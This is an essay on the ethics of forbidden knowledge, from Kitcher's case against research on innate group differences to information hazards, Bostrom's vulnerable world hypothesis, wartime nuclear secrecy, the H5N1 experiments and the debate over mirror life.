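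Other research does harm only when someone uses the results. Scientists often say that whoever applies their findings is responsible for the consequences. Philip Kitcher tests this claim with an invented case in *Unacceptable Images*, the first chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). If research revealed that cooking broccoli, bananas and bluefish in the right proportions caused an explosion far larger than the one at Hiroshima, a scientist who published the recipe could hardly put all the blame on the people who followed it. Real cases are seldom so clear, apart from some research relevant to weapons.

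It is harder to say whether a question can be wrong to pursue when the methods are decent and the answer can't be used as a weapon. The usual example is whether racial groups differ in intelligence for genetic reasons. According to the Prindle Institute's *Forbidden Knowledge*, many studies of race and intelligence contained serious mistakes, but some critics think scientists should not ask the question even if they could avoid them. These critics worry about what will happen to other people, unlike medieval critics of curiosity, who worried mostly about the inquirer's soul.

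### Kitcher's argument

In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson published *Sociobiology*, which explained social behaviour in terms of evolution. Critics read him as claiming that existing sex roles and inequalities were inevitable, and said this claim was unproven and politically dangerous. Wilson replied that they had misread him, and he accused them of threatening free inquiry. They denied the accusation, but Kitcher asks whether they could instead have defended limits on inquiry.

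He imagines a disadvantaged group and the hypothesis that its members are naturally less suited to some desirable role, such as running a company. His argument is roughly this:

1. Most people used to believe the hypothesis, which is partly why the group is worse off, and many still believe it in private.
2. If people think new research supports the hypothesis, the old belief will revive. If they think the research refutes it, little will change.
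3. A revival would make the group's lives worse, for example because governments would cut programmes that help its members.
4. People tend to think the hypothesis has more support than it does.
5. The evidence will probably be indecisive, but the bias is so strong that most people will treat it as near proof.
6. We should not do things that we can expect to make badly off people worse off.
7. So scientists should not pursue this research.

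Suppose research can have only two results: one that people take as hostile to a group, which lowers the group's well-being by 100 units, and a favourable one, which raises it by 10. The research is then expected to do more harm than good if the hostile result is more than about 9% likely (10/110). Kitcher thinks a favourable result would bring the group no real gain, in which case the research is expected to do more harm than good if there is any chance of a hostile result.

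Bias in how the public reads the results can matter more than the evidence. Suppose the research has a 1% chance of clearly supporting the hypothesis, a 19% chance of clearly refuting it and an 80% chance of being indecisive. If everyone reads the results accurately, and an indecisive result changes nothing, the group can expect to gain 0.9 units. If everyone treats an indecisive result as support for the hypothesis, the group can expect to lose about 79 units. Even a 2% chance that the public misreads an indecisive result this way would turn the expected gain into an expected loss.

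Kitcher admits that establishing the claims about social effects would take a lot of sociological work. He is more confident about the bias, because he sees the same pattern from nineteenth-century skull measurements to modern studies of heredity. Scientists announce that some group is naturally inferior, many people believe them, critics slowly expose the errors, and after a pause a new version of the claim appears.

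He also describes a more modest view, that scientists should demand stronger evidence when mistakes would be harmful. If wrongly accepting a claim does 100 units of harm and wrongly rejecting it does 5, scientists should accept it only if it is more than about 95% likely to be true. This allows the research to go ahead, but it won't protect the group if the public ignores the scientists' caution.

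### Objections to the argument

Opponents of Galileo or Darwin could have used similar reasoning to stop them. Kitcher replies that the public was biased against Galileo's and Darwin's conclusions, so people were unlikely to believe them on weak evidence. Researchers who claim that races differ innately contradict what most academics say, but agree with what many other people privately think. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on private beliefs, which are hard to measure and differ between countries.

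Kitcher's reading of history is also open to question. Critics eventually exposed the errors in each of his cases, which suggests that open debate can correct them. *Two Millian Arguments* contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Helen Longino, who thinks a community can overcome bias if its members freely criticise one another's hypotheses and background assumptions. Kitcher can answer that correction takes decades and the group concerned suffers in the meantime. But he also says that anyone who reads the history differently is showing the bias he describes, and if disagreement counts as evidence of bias, no historian could prove him wrong.

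The claim that favourable results bring no real benefit is doubtful. James Flynn showed in the 1980s that average IQ scores had risen greatly within a few generations, much too fast for genes to explain. His work grew out of attempts to answer claims about innate racial differences, and it became one of the main arguments against them. In the forthcoming article *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, the philosopher D. Hicks describes a similar reply to Kitcher, made by Kathleen Okruhlik in 2025. Okruhlik thinks Mill would have wanted more research, including "oppositional research" that develops and tests antiracist and anti-sexist theories. Hicks answers that people could misuse this research too, but that it carries much less risk than research meant to show that inequality is innate.

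The moral premise is also too broad. Engineers who develop driverless lorries can expect to put many low-paid drivers out of work. Most people would want governments to help the drivers, but would not conclude that the engineers must stop. Kitcher's 1997 version of the rule was stricter still. According to Hicks, it permitted research only if it was expected to benefit the underprivileged. Taken literally, that would rule out much of astronomy. The premise is more plausible if it allows large benefits to others to outweigh a small loss, but then anyone who relies on it has to compare the benefits with the loss.

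Aikin and Talisse find Kitcher's proposal inadequate for a different reason, adapted from Bernard Williams. Williams objected that utilitarianism requires people to abandon the projects that matter most to them whenever doing something else would produce more good overall. Research programmes also need long commitments, often from scientists in several fields and countries, who can't drop their work each time public opinion shifts. This objection is stronger for projects already under way than for decisions about whether to start one. Even then, drug companies do abandon trials after years of work if the drug turns out to harm patients.

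### Mill on free inquiry

The most famous defence of open discussion is in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that an opinion we suppress may be true, since nobody is infallible. Even a false opinion may contain part of the truth. And if nobody challenges a true opinion, people hold it as a prejudice and eventually forget what it means. A teacher who insists that races have equal abilities, but has never had to explain how anyone knows this, will struggle to answer a pupil who has spent an evening reading racist websites.

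Kitcher accepts these arguments for many subjects but thinks Mill's deeper concern was people's freedom to choose and pursue their own good. A girl who hears all her life that science has proved her unfit for engineering has less of this freedom, even if no law stops her. So Kitcher thinks Mill's own principles can count against some research. He compares such research to racial abuse, which drives people out of a discussion. The comparison is weak for careful research, which, unlike an insult, gives data and methods that other people can check and dispute.

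Hicks relies instead on Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Hicks reads it as saying that preventing harm is also a sufficient reason for a restriction, and argues that research on innate racial differences causes harm, since white supremacists have used human genetics to justify violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, in 2022. But Mill denied that the risk of harm always justifies interference. He also said that people may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish them for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A journal article is usually more like the printed opinion than the speech to the mob.

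Some philosophers object to racist scientists for failing to respond to criticism of their work. Hicks thinks this misses the main objection, which is that the scientists' moral views are odious. That is a reason to condemn a scientist who wants to prove that some races deserve fewer rights, but a weaker reason to condemn the question being studied, because Flynn examined much of the same evidence while hoping for the opposite conclusion.

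Some moral questions could not be investigated if researchers were never allowed to defend an immoral view. In 2020, when Princeton faculty members proposed a committee to investigate and discipline racist research, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman objected in The Daily Princetonian. She argued that scholars studying what racism is will propose some false theories, and that defending a false theory of racism may be racist. The committee would therefore have to decide what racism is before it could decide who was allowed to study that question.

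### Bans, rules and disapproval

Kitcher thinks scientists ought to avoid research into innate differences between races and sexes, but he calls a ban "a further, illegitimate, step". *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement* wrongly describes him as wanting to prohibit such research. He thinks a ban would probably do more damage than the research. If a child asked why nobody may study racial differences in IQ, the obvious answer would be that everyone knows what the studies would find. He expects withdrawing public money to have the same effect, and worries that his own chapter might too.

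Kitcher has little hope that scientists will restrain themselves, because those drawn to such questions will usually find some reason to think that the old mistakes no longer apply. He recommends research into when open debate leads people towards the truth and when it fails to.

Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, accuses Kitcher of inconsistency, because people who suspect a government of hiding an uncomfortable truth can also suspect a scientific community that only discourages the question. Since both invite suspicion, Victor prefers explicit limits, which at least give vulnerable groups some protection. She suggests extending to research the American legal idea of "disparate impact", under which an employer's policy may be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally.

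Experience supports the first part of her criticism. Hicks reports that researchers who favour genetic explanations of racial inequality have complained for decades of a taboo on their work, although mainstream journals have regularly published it. So the suspicion that Kitcher fears has arisen even without a ban. But a legal limit could make it worse, because a scientist in court attracts more sympathy than one whose colleagues disapprove of him.

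Legal limits on research also give power to whoever governs. Hicks recounts that in March 2025 the White House issued an executive order criticising a museum exhibit for promoting the view that race is a social construct and not a biological reality. A government with the power to restrict research on race could use that power against the scholars Victor would want to protect.

Victor makes another point that may be more useful than her proposal. If scientists discovered that alcoholism had a genetic cause, this would be no reason to stop helping alcoholics, and might be a reason to help them more. The same is true of any natural difference in ability. Much of the harm Kitcher describes comes from the mistaken inference that innate disadvantages are not worth correcting, and people can challenge that inference without restricting any research.

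Janet Kourany goes further than Kitcher in *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (2016), which argues for tighter restrictions on research into racial and sexual differences in cognitive ability. She reasons from restrictions that scientists already accept, which Hicks lists as ethical review of research, rules that require clinical trials to include women and minority men, and limits on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. These restrictions protect other people's rights by limiting scientists' freedom, and she thinks similar limits are justified for research into cognitive differences.

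These precedents support her less than they seem to. Ethical review mostly controls what researchers do to their subjects. The rules on clinical trials require researchers to ask more questions, such as whether a drug works as well in women. The limits on virus experiments come closest to supporting her, but their main purpose is to keep dangerous organisms, and the instructions for making them, away from people who would misuse them. None of these rules forbids a scientist to study a question by safe methods on the grounds that the public might draw the wrong conclusion.

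As a compromise, Hicks proposes raising the standard that risky research must meet before it receives money, publication or prizes. A 2023 report on the genetics of human behaviour, written by both supporters and critics of the field, took a similar position. They agreed that without a compelling justification, scientists should not compare racial or ethnic groups on sensitive traits, and funders and journals should not support such work. They also agreed that no current method could produce valid conclusions about these differences. They disagreed about whether a good method would be enough to justify a comparison, or whether the expected benefits would also have to outweigh the risks.

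This is the most workable of the proposals, because funders already turn down weak studies and can explain the decision without mentioning politics. It would not satisfy Kitcher, who expects even refusing funding to look like suppression. But a researcher who is told that her method cannot separate genes from environment can look for a better one, whereas a better method would not help her if the question were banned.

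### What scientists already avoid

Scientists avoid many questions that no law forbids. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Kempner, Perlis and Merz conducted 10 pilot and 41 in-depth interviews with researchers at leading American universities in seven fields, including genetics, sociology and computer science. Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?* reports that about 42% said their work had been a target of public censure. According to CBS News, half felt constrained by formal limits, such as the federal funding rules on embryonic stem cells, and more than half by informal or unspoken rules.

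Some of the scientists interviewed avoided research on dogs and other higher mammals because they feared animal-rights activists. In a later article based on the same 41 interviews, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) argued that scientists create forbidden knowledge largely through their everyday working practices. For example, a doctoral student may learn from a supervisor's raised eyebrow that a topic would end her career.

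Merz said the 2005 study was not designed to measure how common such constraints are, and 41 interviews at leading departments could not do so. He also said nobody really knows what research is not being done. The interviews do show that informal limits, not just bans, can strongly restrict inquiry.

Political pressure can also discourage research that helps disadvantaged people. Kempner later studied scientists whose grants from the US National Institutes of Health had come under political attack. Most of these grants funded research on behaviour that affects the spread of HIV. Nobody had shown that the scientists' research met anything like Kitcher's conditions. The agency reviewed more than 200 grants, defended every one and cut none. Kempner interviewed 30 of the 162 lead researchers and received survey replies from 82. About half of the respondents said they now left controversial words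 out of their applications, and about a quarter said they had dropped whole topics.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 1999 that debates about forbidding knowledge distract people from the more important matter of who chooses what to study, and how. Every choice of research expresses values, and the people who make it never know all the consequences. Kitcher notes, for example, that American politicians paid for the Human Genome Project but refused to complete a giant particle collider, which would have cost about ten times as much. They refused because they cared more about other things, not because they thought it was wrong to study particles. Kitcher adds that even harmless research may be unjustified because of the good its researchers could have done instead.

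Johnson is right that nobody can choose what to research without appealing to values. But declining to fund research is different from forbidding it. An astronomer who fails to get a grant can still watch the sky from her garden and apply again next year.

### The duties of an inquirer

People may also have duties simply as inquirers, whatever they investigate. Jane Friedman argued in 2020 that the norms of inquiry can conflict with ordinary norms of belief. Suppose someone wants to count the windows of a skyscraper. Listening to the people around her would give her good evidence for many other truths, which she would be entitled to believe, but she would lose count, so she has to ignore that evidence to answer her own question.

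This may be only practical advice. David Thorstad concludes that inquiry has no special epistemic norms, meaning norms that concern knowledge and belief instead of practical success. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* objects that an inquiry may have rules of its own once it has begun, even if the reasons for starting or abandoning it are practical. A detective might reasonably drop a case because it costs too much, but if she keeps working on it, she should not ignore a witness because his evidence is inconvenient. Such norms concern how to investigate, so they could not make any topic off limits.

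The mathematician W. K. Clifford thought people have a moral duty to believe only what the evidence supports. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), he imagines a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is seaworthy. The owner talks himself out of these doubts without having the ship inspected, and it sinks with everyone on board. Clifford says the owner is guilty of their deaths, although he sincerely believed the ship was safe. He would have been just as much in the wrong, Clifford says, if the ship had arrived safely.

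Clifford's reason was partly social. Quillette's *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind* (2021) quotes his view that our beliefs "help to create the world in which posterity will live". It concludes that people should also say what they think, since a society's knowledge is a common resource that everyone helps to maintain. Clifford's rule is probably too strict for everyday life, but it is sensible for a shipowner responsible for other people's lives.

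Clifford and Kitcher are less opposed than they seem. If the evidence about innate differences is indecisive, as Kitcher expects, Clifford would condemn the public for treating it as proof. He would add that avoiding the research does not entitle anyone to be certain of the answer. Someone can follow both by declining to study the subject and admitting how much she doesn't know. But Clifford's shipowner had no right to leave his question alone, because his passengers' safety depended on the answer.

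Rima Basu has argued that philosophers need an ethics of inquiry too. Scientists submit their experiments to ethical review, while philosophers usually assume that exploring ideas is harmless. Basu calls philosophical inquiry morally hazardous because people outside universities act on what philosophers write. One of her examples is a US Supreme Court case about an employer who dismissed a transgender woman, in which several briefs cited a philosopher's sceptical work on gender identity.

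Basu is right that an argument can have victims, but ethical review would not suit philosophy well. A medical committee protects particular patients from procedures that researchers describe in advance. A philosopher often does not know what she will conclude until she has written the paper, and the people it may affect are not her research subjects. The court also received a brief from philosophers on the other side, and in 2020 it ruled in the employee's favour.

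## Knowledge that gives people the means to do great harm

Unlike the research that worries Kitcher, which does harm mainly when people misread it, a recipe for nerve gas does harm when someone understands it correctly. In 2011 Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for any risk that comes from spreading true information, whether the information hurts people directly or enables someone to hurt them.

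Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be hazardous. A bare idea can be hazardous too, because people try harder to do something once they know it is possible. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. Even a warning can be hazardous if people learn from it which of many known facts are dangerous. In a 1999 memo, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

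### Whether harming is easier than helping

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend an argument that they first made in 2008 and developed in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They think advancing knowledge is dangerous unless people also become more moral:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people. Cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that improve people's thinking, would speed this up.
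3. In a large population, a few people will want to do such harm unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody yet knows how to bring about so large a moral improvement.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes this worse until someone finds an effective way to improve people morally.

To support the first premise, they point out that anyone with a car can kill several people by driving into a crowd, but few drivers ever get the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card.

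Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, rejects this premise. Persson and Savulescu (2008) had written that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in a couple of minutes, and that it is almost never possible to save that many lives so quickly. Harris answers that in 2009 an airline passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up a plane carrying 290 people, and that vaccination has ended smallpox permanently. Persson and Savulescu reply that a rescuer is rarely in the right place when a threat arises. They add that eradicating smallpox took ten years and a programme covering every country, whereas English colonists spread it with infected blankets.

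They are probably right that people have more opportunities to kill than to rescue. They also claim that killing someone does more harm than saving her does good, because her future depends on many conditions besides the rescue. This is less convincing, since they define a benefit as making someone better off than she would have been without the act. If a swimmer pulls a drowning woman out of a river and she lives for another forty years, she gains the same forty years she would have lost if someone had drowned her.

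Their argument doesn't depend on that claim, because some harms are too large for any later good to make up for. They define "Ultimate Harm" as making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody can do the reverse and guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

The third premise depends on how many people have the means to do harm. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions if they could. If 1,000 people have the means, there is about a 0.1% chance that at least one of them is willing. If ten million have the means, we should expect ten to be willing. If the rate were half that, we should still expect five, and the chance of there being none would be under 1%. So even if more intelligent people are somewhat less likely to commit ordinary crimes, this gives little protection against a weapon that millions of people could make.

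### Drugs, education and freedom

Persson and Savulescu want researchers to look urgently for drugs or genetic treatments that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they wrote that if safe and effective treatments of this kind existed, they should be compulsory.

Harris thinks better reasoning is the most reliable kind of moral enhancement. Racism, for example, rests largely on false beliefs, and education, law and public disapproval have greatly reduced it within a century. A drug that weakened strong aversions might also weaken the horror people ought to feel at torture. Intelligence also helps against dangers that don't come from wickedness, such as asteroids, new diseases and careless mistakes. People die waiting for discoveries that could have saved them.

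Better reasoning is less help against someone who understands the harm and wants to cause it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists, who made the nerve gas that killed more than a dozen people in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Two years earlier, the cult had sprayed anthrax over part of the city. It used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody died, but more competent biologists might have killed thousands.

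Harris also values the freedom to do wrong. He quotes Milton's God, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement would not take freedom away. If people can be free when causes fully determine their choices, a treatment that causes them to choose well leaves them free. If freedom requires choices that nothing fully determines, no treatment could completely control those choices. They add that a kind person who could not bring herself to act cruelly is no less free than someone who sometimes does.

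This is a good answer about the person who takes the drug, but it doesn't settle who may force her to take it. A government that could choose its citizens' motives would have the kind of unchecked power that Pettit called domination. If it chose badly, the citizens might no longer want to object.

Andersson (2014) argues in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed* that the moral defects that make enhancement desirable may also stop people from adopting it. Someone who doesn't care about strangers has little reason to take a drug that would make him care.

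Moral enhancement treatments would also have to come from the science that Persson and Savulescu fear. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argues that moral enhancement may depend on progress that cognitive enhancement would accelerate. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, agree that delaying one could delay the other. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never proposed a delay. They want both kinds, with some of the extra scientific effort going into moral enhancement.

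*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two kinds of enhancement can be separated, since improving someone's thinking partly means cultivating moral goods. For instance, a researcher who can't admit a mistake will reason badly. But this overlap offers limited protection against harm, because a weapons chemist can be honest about his measurements and still be indifferent to his victims.

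### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn and never being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, some of the students it sent home would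 have guessed the reason.

According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

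A black ball could cause disaster even if nobody wanted destruction. A new weapon might give whoever struck first such an advantage that two frightened governments would each feel compelled to use it. A cheap, useful product might do slight damage that became disastrous when billions of people bought it. Scientists might also cause a disaster by mistake. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. During the Second World War, physicists had also calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

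Bostrom says that humanity has avoided a black ball by luck. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that luck is very hard to prove. An unbroken run of survivable inventions is also what we would see if there were no black balls. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses "Friendly World Hypothesis" for roughly the opposite view, that a black ball is extremely unlikely ever to appear.

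The lack of a black ball so far is only weak evidence for this more optimistic view. If each invention had a 0.3% chance of being a black ball, there would be about a 5% chance of drawing a thousand without finding one. At that rate, the next thousand would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Later inventions may also be more dangerous than earlier ones.

Nielsen warns against treating ignorance of a danger as evidence that it doesn't exist. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each coated in a thin protective layer. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they learned enough chemistry to light a fire, it could spread across the whole planet.

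Ćirković also thinks the urn model is too crude, because inventors don't choose blindly. Engineers can often see where a line of research leads, and he proposes mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones in advance. Bostrom accepts part of this and recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, for example by avoiding research that would make laser uranium enrichment cheaper and by improving the detection of disease outbreaks.

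### Watching everyone

If anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction, Bostrom thinks moral improvement would do little to prevent disaster unless it reached almost everybody. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to use such weapons might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose 1,000 people are willing, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Stopping 500 of them prevents the disaster only if more than 500 are needed, and the chance of that is about 10%.

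A more general protection would be to watch everyone all the time. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that each person wears around the neck. Software alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. He argues that states might need to build such a system before a black ball appears, because a dangerous discovery could be used within days.

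He also says the system could protect dictators from rebellion and frighten people into conformity, but does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He concedes that domestic surveillance would not stop governments from attacking each other. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that worldwide state surveillance would not help even if the hypothesis were true.

Wrongful accusations would be a serious problem. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be about 8,000 among eight billion people. A system that wrongly accused only one innocent person in 1,000 would accuse about eight million, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing 100 innocent people for every plotter.

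Surveillance might also create the enemies it is meant to find. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule drives some people to want everything destroyed. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional character is not evidence that this happens often, but Bostrom's calculation would have to include anyone whom the surveillance system made willing to cause such destruction.

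### Giving the worse forecast more weight

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when the survival or nature of humanity is at stake, we should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He also thought that people may gamble with what belongs to them, but not with the existence of future generations.

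The most common objection is that this rule forbids too much, because people can imagine almost any invention leading to catastrophe. Jonas can answer that the rule applies only to threats to humanity as a whole, so it would not stop a company from testing a new painkiller. But even when humanity as a whole is at stake, both developing a technology and forgoing it may risk catastrophe. For example, the technology that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also be used to push one towards it.

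Bostrom describes a harder case, in which the wartime physicists found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and needed ten more years of study to find out whether it would. Waiting might have let Hitler build the bomb first. Jonas's rule seems to favour waiting, since extinction is worse than a Nazi victory. But it would still favour waiting if the chance of ignition were one in a trillion and a Nazi victory were almost certain, which is absurd. So the rule can't replace estimates of probability. It is more useful when nobody can make a good estimate, as a reason to require those who would impose the risk to show that it is small.

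### When any one group can act alone

Even careful people can cause harm when any one of them can make a decision that affects everyone. Suppose ten groups could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus. All want what is best for humanity, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one group publishes is about 40%. With 50 groups, that chance rises to about 92%.

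*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that when well-meaning agents each follow their own judgement, someone will act more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may pay too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, the group that publishes is the one most optimistic about the consequences.

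Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents defer partly to one another's judgment. If the ten groups agreed to publish only when at least six of them thought it safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 40% to about three in a million. This assumes their mistakes are independent. If they all relied on the same study, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance would be 5% with or without a vote.

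A rule that prevents rash action can also prevent good action. If the information is safe and useful, but each group has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, giving every group a veto would block publication 40% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The Tuskegee study ended because Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, told a journalist about it after officials had decided to continue it.

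His case differs from publishing the recipe for a virus because officials could have resumed the study if he had been wrong, but nobody can make a published recipe secret again. Deferring to others therefore makes most sense when the act can't be undone and they have no wrongdoing of their own to hide.

### The physicists' secrets

In early 1939 Szilard asked physicists in several countries to stop publishing their results on chain reactions. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. The others' silence became nearly useless in April, when the Paris team published a measurement suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. Within days German physicists were writing to their government about it.

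A second attempt in 1940 went better. American journals began to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which kept back work on plutonium. Fermi also withheld his finding that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists had wrongly concluded from their own measurements that it could not, and relied on scarce heavy water. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the United States was building a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

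The physicists had kept their results from Germany, but this did not prevent the bomb from being built. Szilard himself helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously. Many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Germany would build one first, yet most carried on after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat was an exception, leaving in 1944 when he learned that the Germans were not close to building one.

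In a 1947 lecture, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, said that "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". He was echoing Genesis, but the comparison needs care, because the chemists who discovered fission in 1938 were not trying to make a weapon and it is hard to see what they did wrong. The choices that could be blamed came later, when scientists decided to build the bomb and governments decided where to drop it.

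### From Asilomar to bird flu

Biologists had more success when they postponed experiments instead of hiding results. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

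The US government issued official guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them when the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 bacteria were producing human insulin for people with diabetes. The pause therefore did little harm, although nobody can tell how much it prevented. The scientists at Asilomar said little about deliberate misuse. The Soviet Union sent a delegation while it was starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons.

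By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They had finished this dangerous work before anyone tried to stop them. In December 2011, an American government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. The pause lasted about a year.

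A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full, partly because the results might help countries watch for dangerous mutations. The advisory board then reviewed revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's, and the journals published both that year. The argument about the experiments themselves continued, and from 2014 to 2017 the US government paused new funding for research that might make flu and some other viruses more dangerous.

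### Mirror life

Scientists are trying to prevent the danger posed by mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it. It could then spread widely and kill people, animals and plants.

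Several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the risks. They thought making one would take at least another decade. They published a 299-page report on the danger, although a warning can attract people who want a weapon. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a July 2026 report in which RAND argues that secrecy would be impractical and destabilising, because the materials and skills are available around the world. Its researchers want the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) explains that this has to happen early because, once a viable organism existed, the knowledge of how to copy and modify it could spread too quickly to contain.

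Governments and international bodies have begun to act. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that in March 2026 a United Nations scientific advisory board called the risks "extraordinarily high", and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the United States banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But there is no binding worldwide ban, and private laboratories can ignore many of the restrictions on public money.

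Mirror bacteria may also be possible sooner than the scientists first thought. Researchers at the University of Minnesota reported in 2026 that they had assembled a synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations, though it was neither a mirror cell nor fully alive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that a powerful enough AI could greatly speed up work on creating a mirror bacterium.

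Much of the feared harm is still extrapolation, and some of it could be confirmed only by making a mirror organism. Jonas's rule suits this case unusually well because, according to The Straits Times, creating mirror life has hardly any benefit apart from the scientific achievement. Giving up individual mirror-image molecules would mean losing much more. The body breaks them down slowly, so they can make long-lasting drugs, and doctors already give dialysis patients one built almost entirely from mirror-image amino acids. Scientists have not agreed where to stop, since some techniques for making these drugs would also bring them closer to making a mirror bacterium.
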